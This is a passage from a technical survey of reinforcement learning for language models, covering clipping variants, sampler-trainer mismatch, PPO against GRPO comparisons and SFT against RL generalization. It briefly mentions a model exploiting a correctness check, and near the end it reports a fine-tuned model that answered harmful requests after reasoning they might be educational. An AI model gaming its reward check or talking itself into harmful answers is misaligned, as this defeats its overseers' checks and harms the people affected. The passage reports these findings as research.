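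*DAPO* attributes part of the problem to the upper clipping limit. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The model can therefore become more certain of likely tokens much more easily than it can adopt rare ones.

The remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because reducing it would let training push rare tokens toward zero. The rare token's probability can now rise to 0.0128. The difference is small for one batch, but if every batch raised it by the maximum, the probability would reach 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. Clip-Higher kept entropy up and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%.

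A higher limit doesn't change how the ratio weights tokens inside the range. In a correct completion, a token with a ratio of 1.2 gets twice the weight of one with a ratio of 0.6. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that this weighting favors tokens that have already gained probability, and so raises their weights further at the next update.

### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

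MiniMax found that clipping removed some of the most useful tokens. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often begin a new line of reasoning, but MiniMax's base model gave them low probabilities. The first update on a batch raised their ratios past the upper limit, so they contributed nothing to the remaining 15 updates. Raising the limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

Its alternative, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), caps the weight instead of dropping the token. For each token it maximizes

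$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,c)\big)\,A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the cap and sg tells the training program to treat the weight as a constant. Take a token with a ratio of 3 in a correct completion from the running example, whose GRPO advantage is 1.73. PPO's clipping gives it no gradient. With a cap of 2, CISPO gives it a weight of $2\cdot1.73=3.46$. In exchange, nothing in CISPO stops the model from moving further in the same direction. Lambert describes the method as accepting some bias to control the variance without losing any token's gradient. On Qwen2.5-32B, it matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps.

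The same cap, under its older name of truncated importance sampling (TIS), can correct for differences between the two programs. Here the ratio is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the probability the sampler recorded. Developers can combine this capped ratio with PPO's clipping, which limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself. A variant called masked importance sampling drops tokens with extreme ratios.

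*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the cap causes the most bias on low-probability tokens. Varying the cap with the token's probability cut this bias by more than half for tokens with probabilities below 0.3, but increased it for likely tokens.

### One ratio for the whole completion

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced GSPO, argue that a per-token ratio doesn't do its job. A ratio corrects a distribution only on average over many samples, and training usually has just one sample of the next token after any given text. They also argue that since the reward is for the whole completion, the ratio should be too. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

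$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If $s_i$ passes the limit, GSPO drops or keeps the whole completion depending on its advantage, as PPO does for each token. If GSPO drops the completion, none of its tokens contribute to the gradient. Otherwise, they all get the same weight.

Averaging keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so the limits have to be tight. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. A completion of 1,000 tokens reaches the upper limit when it becomes about 1.5 times as likely, and one of 10,000 tokens when it becomes about 55 times as likely. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

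GSPO's result is convincing, but the theory behind it is less so. The exact correction for a whole completion is the product of its token ratios. GSPO takes a root of that product to control the variance, so its correction is no longer exact. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, found that GRPO learned almost equally well without its importance weights as long as it kept the clipping. GSPO's advantage may therefore come more from what it clips than from how it weights the remaining tokens.

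### Replaying the choice of experts

GSPO was particularly helpful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. After one update to the 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text had changed. Such changes can make token probabilities jump, and GRPO failed to train the model properly.

Zheng and colleagues first used routing replay, which records the experts the old policy used for each token and makes the updated model use the same ones when computing the ratios. A later version, described by Wang (2026), records the experts during sampling, so it also removes differences in routing between the two programs. Replay takes extra memory and communication. Training with GSPO was stable without it, because GSPO uses an average over the whole completion, which a few large changes in token probabilities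 barely affect.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin asked why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small mismatches when SFT works well on text from an entirely different model. Suppose there are two possible tokens and every completion earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each token a probability of 0.50, but rounding makes the sampler give the first one 0.52. Sampling the first token raises its score by 0.50, and sampling the second lowers it by 0.50. The average change is

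$$0.52\cdot0.50-0.48\cdot0.50=+0.02$$

so the trainer moves toward the sampler for no reason. The sampler then receives the new weights, the same rounding error puts it ahead again, and the trainer keeps chasing it. SFT on a fixed set of texts has no such loop, because its target stays still.

In general, let $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which statisticians call the score. The average update at a given point in the text is

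$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]+\text{Cov}_\mu(R,s)$$

The first term is this drift, and the second is the learning signal. Without a mismatch, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$ is zero and the drift vanishes. Score centering subtracts $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$ from every score. In the example, the changes become +0.48 and −0.52, which average to zero under $\mu$.

GRPO's baseline doesn't remove the drift, because its advantages average zero across a problem's completions but not at each point within a completion. After the correct factoring in the running example, the average advantage is +0.81, so the trainer still drifts toward the sampler there. A perfect value model would remove the drift by subtracting the right baseline at each token, but no value model tested so far is close to perfect.

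Recording the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take about 20 terabytes for a large batch. Marek and Ryabinin kept only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and used the trainer's probabilities for the rest, which slowed training by less than 1%. They also trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters while storing the sampler's numbers with progressively fewer bits. With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also reduced the sampler's stored intermediate results to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy and TIS 51%. In the most extreme setting, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%.

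Marek and Ryabinin tested old samples by giving the sampler new weights only every 64 steps. Score centering worked best in combination with truncated or masked importance sampling. Training with PPO's or DAPO's clipping did not collapse in this test, but it did with an 8-bit sampler. The researchers chose these extreme conditions to produce in a few hundred steps the effects that a milder mismatch might cause in a much longer run.

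Marek and Ryabinin found that estimating the average score from the top 128 tokens worked as well as using the exact average. Bai and colleagues later got better results with randomly sampled tokens than with the top 128.

### Which remedies suit PPO and GRPO

| Remedy | Effect on a token outside the limit |
|---|---|
| PPO's clipping | No gradient if the update would move it further out |
| Higher upper clip | The same, but with an upper limit of 1.28 |
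| GSPO | The whole completion loses its gradient if its average ratio is too far out |
| CISPO, truncated importance sampling | The gradient remains, with a capped weight |
| Masked importance sampling | No gradient |
| Routing replay, 32-bit output layer | No limit, but ratios stay closer to 1 |
| Score centering | No limit, but the average score is subtracted |

Most of these remedies work equally well with PPO and GRPO because they don't depend on how the advantage was estimated. *VAPO*, for example, raised the upper clipping limit in PPO. GSPO is an exception that suits GRPO better, since both treat the completion as a unit, and Zheng and colleagues had to write a separate version of it for advantages that differ between tokens. Score centering can be added to either method, but PPO would need it less if its value model were accurate.

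### Whether to keep the KL penalty

In training on preferences, the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where the reward model is most reliable. A correctness check stays accurate as the model moves away from that point, unless the model finds a way to exploit the check. MiniMax, *DAPO*, and Hu and colleagues all left the penalty out, and their models still improved greatly. However, Tülu 3's average score usually fell when the penalty was weaker. The penalty therefore seems unnecessary for learning to solve checkable problems, but it may help preserve other skills.

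A penalty toward the model that generated the samples serves a different purpose, which is to limit the mismatch itself, and its reference changes during training. Bai and colleagues added such a penalty to score centering and tested it on tasks in which an agent's actions affect what it can do next. The table gives average scores in percent over three runs for online shopping (WebShop), a text-based cooking game and app use (AppWorld).

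| Method | WebShop | Cooking | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| PPO-style clipping with importance weights | 75 | 100 | 9 |
| Score centering | 41 | 99 | 12 |
| Score centering with TIS | 52 | 92 | 12 |
| Score centering with TIS and a KL penalty | 75 | 100 | 14 |

The penalty clearly helped score centering on the shopping task, but PPO-style clipping did just as well there and in the cooking game. The lead on AppWorld is small compared with the variation between runs. In mathematics, adding the penalty to a model without mixture-of-experts layers changed accuracy by less than 1 point. Limiting the mismatch seems to matter most for agents, whose early actions affect the steps that follow.

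### What raises the ceiling at large scale

Most of these comparisons used short runs, and a method that leads early may level off sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this. They started from GRPO with DAPO's higher clip and no KL penalty, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and fitted a curve to its accuracy $R$ on held-out problems after an amount of compute $C$:

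$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises.

Replacing DAPO's clipping with CISPO or GSPO made the performance ceiling much higher, and CISPO was slightly better late in training. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers, which brings the sampler's and trainer's probabilities closer together, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as ordinary batches with less compute, and it worked best when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the sampler. It made little difference whether the advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or left undivided.

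Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. Training remained stable, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds such predictions reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable for coding and planning. It reports that the curve usually levels off only very late in training, so a ceiling estimated from a short run is uncertain.

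### How GRPO collapses in search agents

GRPO can fail even while its reward is rising, as it has with agents that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward fell to zero.

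In the run they studied most closely, the probability of correct responses hardly changed at first, although the reward was rising. That probability then fell slowly from about step 60 and sharply after step 120, when the gradients exploded. Entropy rose steeply, and the models began to write nonsense. This is the opposite of the entropy collapse in *DAPO*, so a remedy that increases variety probably would not help.

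Deng and colleagues blame GRPO's use of a single advantage for every token in a completion. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized those searches along with the mistakes that followed, just as it penalized the correct factoring in completion 3. The search results also insert unfamiliar text, which lowers the probability of the tokens the model writes next. Unlikely tokens produce large gradients, so the penalties on wrong responses increasingly outweighed the rewards for correct ones.

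Their remedy adds a penalty when an update makes part of a correct response less likely. A weak penalty delayed the collapse by only about 20 steps, but a stronger one prevented it. Average accuracy on seven question sets reached 44–48%, compared with 31–40% at GRPO's best point before the collapse. One of the smaller models also needed a weaker penalty on the tokens of the final answer to reach this range.

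GSPO also collapsed on this task, so using one ratio per completion does not solve the problem. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trace similar collapses to the mismatch between sampling and training software. Both causes may contribute, but Deng and colleagues point out that a software mismatch alone doesn't explain why PPO has been comparatively stable in search agents. PPO's value model can, in principle, give a good search a higher advantage than the mistake that follows it.

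## PPO against GRPO in direct comparisons

PPO can use its value model to evaluate steps within a completion, while GRPO saves compute and memory by not having one. Direct comparisons have produced opposite rankings. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how many completions go into each update, how heavily PPO relies on its value model, and how long the task is.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

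Both methods should start from the same model and use the same problems and verifier. Matching the samples is harder, because a batch of 512 completions can be eight for each of 64 problems or one for each of 512 problems. *Turn-PPO* (2025), a study of agents that act over several turns, found that GRPO gains from more completions per problem and PPO from more varied problems in each batch, so a split that suits one method can hold back the other. Even with equal samples, PPO uses more compute, because it has to run and train a second network on them.

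The outcome of a comparison also depends on how well each method is tuned, and PPO has more settings to tune. *Turn-PPO* reports that results are very sensitive to the learning rate and that the value model needs a higher one than the policy. In DeepSeek's comparison, part of its work on DeepSeek-R1, PPO did far worse than GRPO on MATH with $\lambda=0.95$ but nearly caught up with $\lambda=1$.

### Five methods on the same mathematics problems

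In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with eight completions per problem. They compared GRPO with standard PPO and three PPO variants. VAPO adapts PPO to long reasoning, SPPO makes one prediction per problem, and their own TPPO tracks changes in the chance of success. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics tests and three tests of other kinds of reasoning.

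| Method | 4B, mathematics | 4B, other | 8B, mathematics | 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 65.6 | 38.5 | 65.2 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 62.8 | 37.5 | 67.6 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 62.7 | 37.6 | 66.7 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 64.5 | 38.0 | 67.8 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 66.9 | 45.9 | 69.7 |

GRPO beat standard PPO by about a point in mathematics. On the other tests, GRPO did better with the smaller model and PPO did better with the larger one. Differences this small could easily change if the training were repeated.

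TPPO's lead in mathematics is much larger, at 6.0 and 7.4 points over the next best method. But Wang and colleagues both developed TPPO and ran the baselines. On a small Llama model, TPPO beat GRPO by only 0.9 points. Their VAPO baseline may also have been weaker than the original. They list the higher clip, the length-dependent $\lambda$ and the SFT loss on correct answers among its components, but don't mention value pretraining, which mattered most in *VAPO*'s own tests.

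*SPPO* reports similar results. Wang and colleagues (a different team) trained two models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. As before, the researchers' own method, here SPPO, scored highest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.1% accuracy with PPO, 47.1% with GRPO and 48.1% with SPPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.4%, 57.4% and 58.1%, respectively.

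Standard PPO and GRPO were both baselines in these two papers, so neither team had an obvious reason to favor one over the other. GRPO scored 0.8 to 3.0 points higher than PPO in mathematics on all five models. Both teams ran standard PPO with $\lambda=1$, so the low $\lambda$ that hurt PPO in DeepSeek's comparison can't explain the gap.

### Results that point the other way

*VAPO* reported the opposite ranking. With Qwen2.5-32B, ByteDance's version of PPO scored about 60% on AIME 2024, compared with the 50% that *DAPO* had reported for its variant of GRPO with the same base model. The gap is only three of the test's 30 problems, though each score averages many attempts. VAPO also changed how the policy was trained, so the value model does not account for the whole difference. Still, the result shows that PPO can compete with a strong version of GRPO on long reasoning if its value model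 is trained carefully.

In *Tricks or Traps?*, the conference version of their study of GRPO's two divisions, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a plain PPO loss with no value model beats both GRPO and DAPO when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch and the loss is averaged over tokens. The method still uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so in this report's terms it is a variant of GRPO, and its success is not evidence for value models. Liu and colleagues attribute the field's conflicting conclusions to differences in experimental settings, training data and starting models.

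### How batch size changes the ranking

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested one of those settings. They varied the number of completions per update from 4 to 4,096 and kept the starting model, problems and verifier the same. GRPO used up to 16 completions per problem and PPO used one. Both methods used masked importance sampling instead of PPO's clipping, so the experiment compares two ways of estimating advantages.

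They also varied how much PPO relied on its value model, using a version of VAPO's formula, $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the completion's length. At the first token of a long completion, the final reward has a weight of about 0.005% when $\alpha=0.1$, 14% when $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% when $\alpha=1.5$. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, over three training runs.

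| Completions per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

PPO did better with small updates. With large ones, GRPO matched the two versions of PPO that relied less on the value model and outperformed the one that relied on it most. GRPO did worse with small updates partly because it gets no learning signal from a problem when all its completions earn the same reward. An update of four completions contained two completions for each of two problems, and at $p=0.25$ the two rewards for a problem are equal 62.5% of the time.

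Wei and colleagues explain the rest by separating two kinds of error. Random noise shrinks as an update averages more completions, but systematic errors from the value model do not. They measure how well an update points in the right direction by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a direction at right angles. For $B$ completions this is approximately

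$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity that an infinitely large update would reach and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose that GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, while PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 1,000 completions, PPO's update is the better one, at 0.57 against 0.45. With 16,000, GRPO's is better, at 0.89 against 0.78. The two are equal at about 4,300.

The formula fitted well in simulated robot tasks, where Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient accurately. In the running task, PPO's average update was always less well aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, but it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. They did not test this explanation on language models, where the optimizers and slightly outdated samples used in training weaken the link between gradient direction and progress.

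Longer tasks are noisier, so GRPO needs more attempts per update to catch up with PPO. In a pendulum-balancing task, GRPO overtook the PPO version with $\alpha=0.1$ at 4 attempts per update when each attempt had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200.

This helps to explain some of the conflicting rankings. *TPPO* used 256 completions per policy update, a size at which neither method did much better than the other in mathematics. The ranking in *VAPO* is harder to explain, because it set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and so relied on the value model even more than the version that did worst with large updates in these experiments. Its much longer completions and its other changes to PPO may have made up for that.

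### Agents that take many steps

An agent's attempt can include dozens of actions, so giving them all the same advantage discards more information than on a short mathematics problem. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal, with up to 64 turns per attempt. The table gives average scores in percent on two test sets.

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
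|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On the terminal tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points, a larger lead than in mathematics, but the lead disappeared with larger updates. Each setting had only one training run, and PPO's value model was given the hidden tests and the target state. In mathematics, where the value model was given the reference solution, removing that solution changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Nobody has run the same check for the terminal tasks, where the hidden tests may help the value model more.

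*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on two Qwen3 models. The scores are percentages for a single attempt, except on Claw-Eval, where the agent had to succeed in all three attempts.

| Test | GRPO, 4B | PPO, 4B | VAPO, 4B | GRPO, 30B | PPO, 30B | VAPO, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 39.3 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 45.2 | 46.7 |
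| GAIA (search) | 33.9 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| HLE (search) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Claw-Eval (tool use) | 48.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| Automation Bench | 4.3 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 13.8 |

GRPO beat PPO on two of the three search tests with the smaller model, but PPO matched or beat GRPO on every test with the larger one. The gap was widest on Automation Bench, where training allowed up to 50 turns instead of 20, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding about longer tasks. PPO's lead also fits the batch size of 256 to 512 attempts, since PPO led on terminal tasks in that range too. However, each method had only one training run per model and setting, and the training tasks for Claw-Eval and Automation Bench are private, so other researchers can't repeat those parts.

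Ren and colleagues proposed a method that estimates an advantage for each turn and then adjusts it for individual tokens, and it beat all the others. Even without the adjustment, when all the tokens in a turn shared one advantage, it beat standard PPO on all three search tests. Some of the benefit of a value model for agents may therefore come from telling good turns from bad ones, which is probably easier than judging every token.

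GRPO can still outperform PPO on shorter tasks. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. With the same verifier and training budget, GRPO reached 57.7% and PPO 55.1%. Rewarding intermediate steps that passed simple checks, such as whether a quoted passage appeared in the source, raised GRPO to 60.2% and PPO to 57.6%. Both methods gained 2.5 points, so where such checks exist, a value model is not the only way to give credit to individual steps.

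### Memory, samples and time

With a common optimizer, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A policy with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB. A value model of the same size needs another 112 GB, while a value model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB. Using the smaller value model would therefore reduce total memory by 39%. *SPPO* measured a saving about a third as large, probably because generating text and storing intermediate results also take a lot of memory.

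PPO doesn't need several completions per problem, and sampling more hardly improved its results in *TPPO*. With the 8B model, standard PPO averaged 37.4% on mathematics with one completion per problem and 37.5% with eight.

*SPPO* reports that its method reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast, and that the 7B model peaked after about 22 hours. Most of the speedup seems to come from sampling one completion per problem instead of eight, which allows more frequent updates. This speedup does not mean PPO is faster when both methods process the same number of completions.

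Wei and colleagues' estimates for the terminal tasks show that GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute at 2,048 attempts per update. At smaller budgets, PPO used less compute. It scored 33.8% with 128 attempts per update and 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of value pretraining, which several runs shared. A developer training only one model would need all of that pretraining, but the total of about 141 GPU-hours would still be less than half of GRPO's.

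### When the evidence favors one method

For mathematics problems with completions of a few thousand tokens, GRPO is the better choice if each update can include about 1,000 completions or more. It is then as accurate as a well-tuned PPO, uses less compute and has fewer settings to tune. For long agent tasks with at most a few hundred attempts per update, PPO looks better, as long as developers pretrain the value model and keep $\lambda$ high enough for the final reward to reach the early steps. The case for PPO is stronger when each attempt takes a lot of compute. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time on the terminal tasks, and that estimate excludes running the environments.

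Between these cases, the differences are too small and depend too much on tuning to show which method is better. TPPO's lead would strengthen the case for PPO in mathematics if other groups reproduced it. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 32 billion parameters, so the ranking for the largest current models is unknown.

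## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO train a model on its own attempts, while SFT usually trains it on finished solutions from another source. When those solutions are good, the model often learns a task faster and better through SFT, but reinforcement learning usually preserves more of its existing abilities. Researchers still disagree about which method carries over better to unfamiliar tasks, and the answer seems to depend heavily on the quality of the solutions used for SFT.

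### When demonstrations do nearly all the work

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compares the methods on 1,877 artificial tasks about failed training runs. Each task presents a faulty configuration and log extracts. The model must name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for each part. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 of the tasks and held back the rest, including 241 with wording and variants not found in the training tasks.

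| Test set | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 0.309 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.325 |
| New variants | 0.340 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.370 |

On the hard tasks, SFT achieved three quarters of the possible improvement. GRPO alone barely changed the score, and GRPO after SFT added a fraction of a point. The main statistical tests covered tasks with calculations or interacting faults. In these tests, the gain from adding GRPO after SFT was significant on the new variants but not on the hard set.

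The conditions favored SFT. Its demonstrations were perfect, because the program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers. SFT went through the training set twice, while GRPO ran for only 60 steps of 16 tasks each and did not finish one pass. Each method had one training run, on one small model.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO added so little after SFT because the remaining errors were systematic, and GRPO gets no signal from a group whose completions all get the same score. When they tested the fine-tuned model, all three of its samples for a task got the same score on 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not fully solved.

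This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. GRPO drew eight samples at a higher temperature, so its groups probably agreed less often than the three test samples did. The explanation also covers only the errors left after SFT. It doesn't account for GRPO's poor result from the original model, which may be due to the short run.

### Stronger teachers and better starting points

Reinforcement learning can produce much larger gains than this, as DeepSeek's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition showed. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 60.4 points, while SFT on correct solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it by 25.5. But when they trained the same model to follow instructions,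 SFT gained more than GRPO, so which method does better depends on the task, even with the same model and teacher.

In mathematics, SFT can outperform reinforcement learning when the teacher is much stronger. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters both ways. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after direct reinforcement learning and 72.6% after SFT on reasoning traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 model.

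Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got a similar result with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 20,000 mathematics problems. SFT on checked reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 66.0%. GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates, reached 19.7%. The two runs did not use equal compute, and the researchers warn that GRPO's result depends on the reward design, so the size of the gap means little.

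DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. Distillation passes on the results of that training with much less compute, but it needs a trained model to learn from. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no better model to distill.

### A change of rules after training

The best-known claim about generalization is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

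Two more tests kept the rules but changed the images. Models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, and models trained on New York streets were tested on streets in cities around the world. In each comparison, SFT and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model and used equal compute.

| Change | Before (%) | After more SFT (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
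| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

PPO improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. Scores for the change of directions are measured per step, so 1.3% means the model got almost every step wrong. It had probably learned to answer with a compass direction regardless of the instructions.

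The harm from SFT under new rules is clearer than the benefit from PPO. With new card values, PPO gained only 3 to 3.5 points, and that gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. In the text version of the card game, the gain was 6.0 points with ten attempts but only 0.5 with one.

PPO also needed some SFT to work at all. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the verifier couldn't find an answer to score. But after too much SFT on one rule, the model kept applying that rule, and PPO could not correct this.

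### When SFT does generalize

Ren and colleagues argue that results like these depend on how long SFT runs, what data it uses and how capable the model is. For example, the SFT data in the card and navigation experiments had no long reasoning traces.

A model fine-tuned on long traces can get worse before it gets better. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the mathematics traces and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 37.5% before training, 27.3% after one pass through the data and 48.5% after eight. Responses averaged about 25,000 tokens after the first pass and 14,000 at the end. The model seems to have copied the length of the traces before it learned to use them. Anyone who stopped training after one pass would have concluded that SFT does not generalize.

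Repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave the 14B model 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only with a high learning rate that never decreased over 16 passes.

The choice of training text made an even larger difference. The table gives results in percent for Qwen3-14B-Base, including the GRPO run that did better on the reasoning tests.

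| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| SFT, full reasoning traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT, the same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| SFT, human solutions from NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| SFT, Countdown with reasoning traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| GRPO | 86.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |

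GRPO improved every score in the table, as Chu and colleagues would have predicted, but SFT on full traces improved all of them more. Training on the NuminaMath solutions, which are often short and skip steps, lowered every score, even in mathematics. Many earlier studies of SFT used this collection, which probably made SFT look worse than it is. Training on the Countdown traces improved programming and science scores, even though the traces contain almost no mathematical knowledge. The habit of trying an approach, checking it and backing up probably carried over.

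Small models did not benefit in the same way. After the same training on full traces, a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and it still wrote about 28,000 tokens per science question.

The full traces also made the 14B model less safe. It fulfilled 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0%, compared with 23.3% after SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning. The model often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and answered it. Ren and colleagues did not report this test for GRPO, so long reasoning in general may have this effect.

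A theoretical argument still favors reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proves for an idealized model that reinforcement learning strengthens every method that works on the training problems, while SFT keeps only the methods in its demonstrations. If a teacher always solved the divisor problem by factoring, SFT would eventually stop the model from listing pairs of divisors, even on new problems where listing is easier. In real training, reinforcement learning can also lose correct methods when it uses few samples. The theorem also doesn't rule out an advantage for SFT when the teacher has better methods than the model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause of the difference in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering what SFT trains on, which fits the results in the table.

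### How much each method forgets

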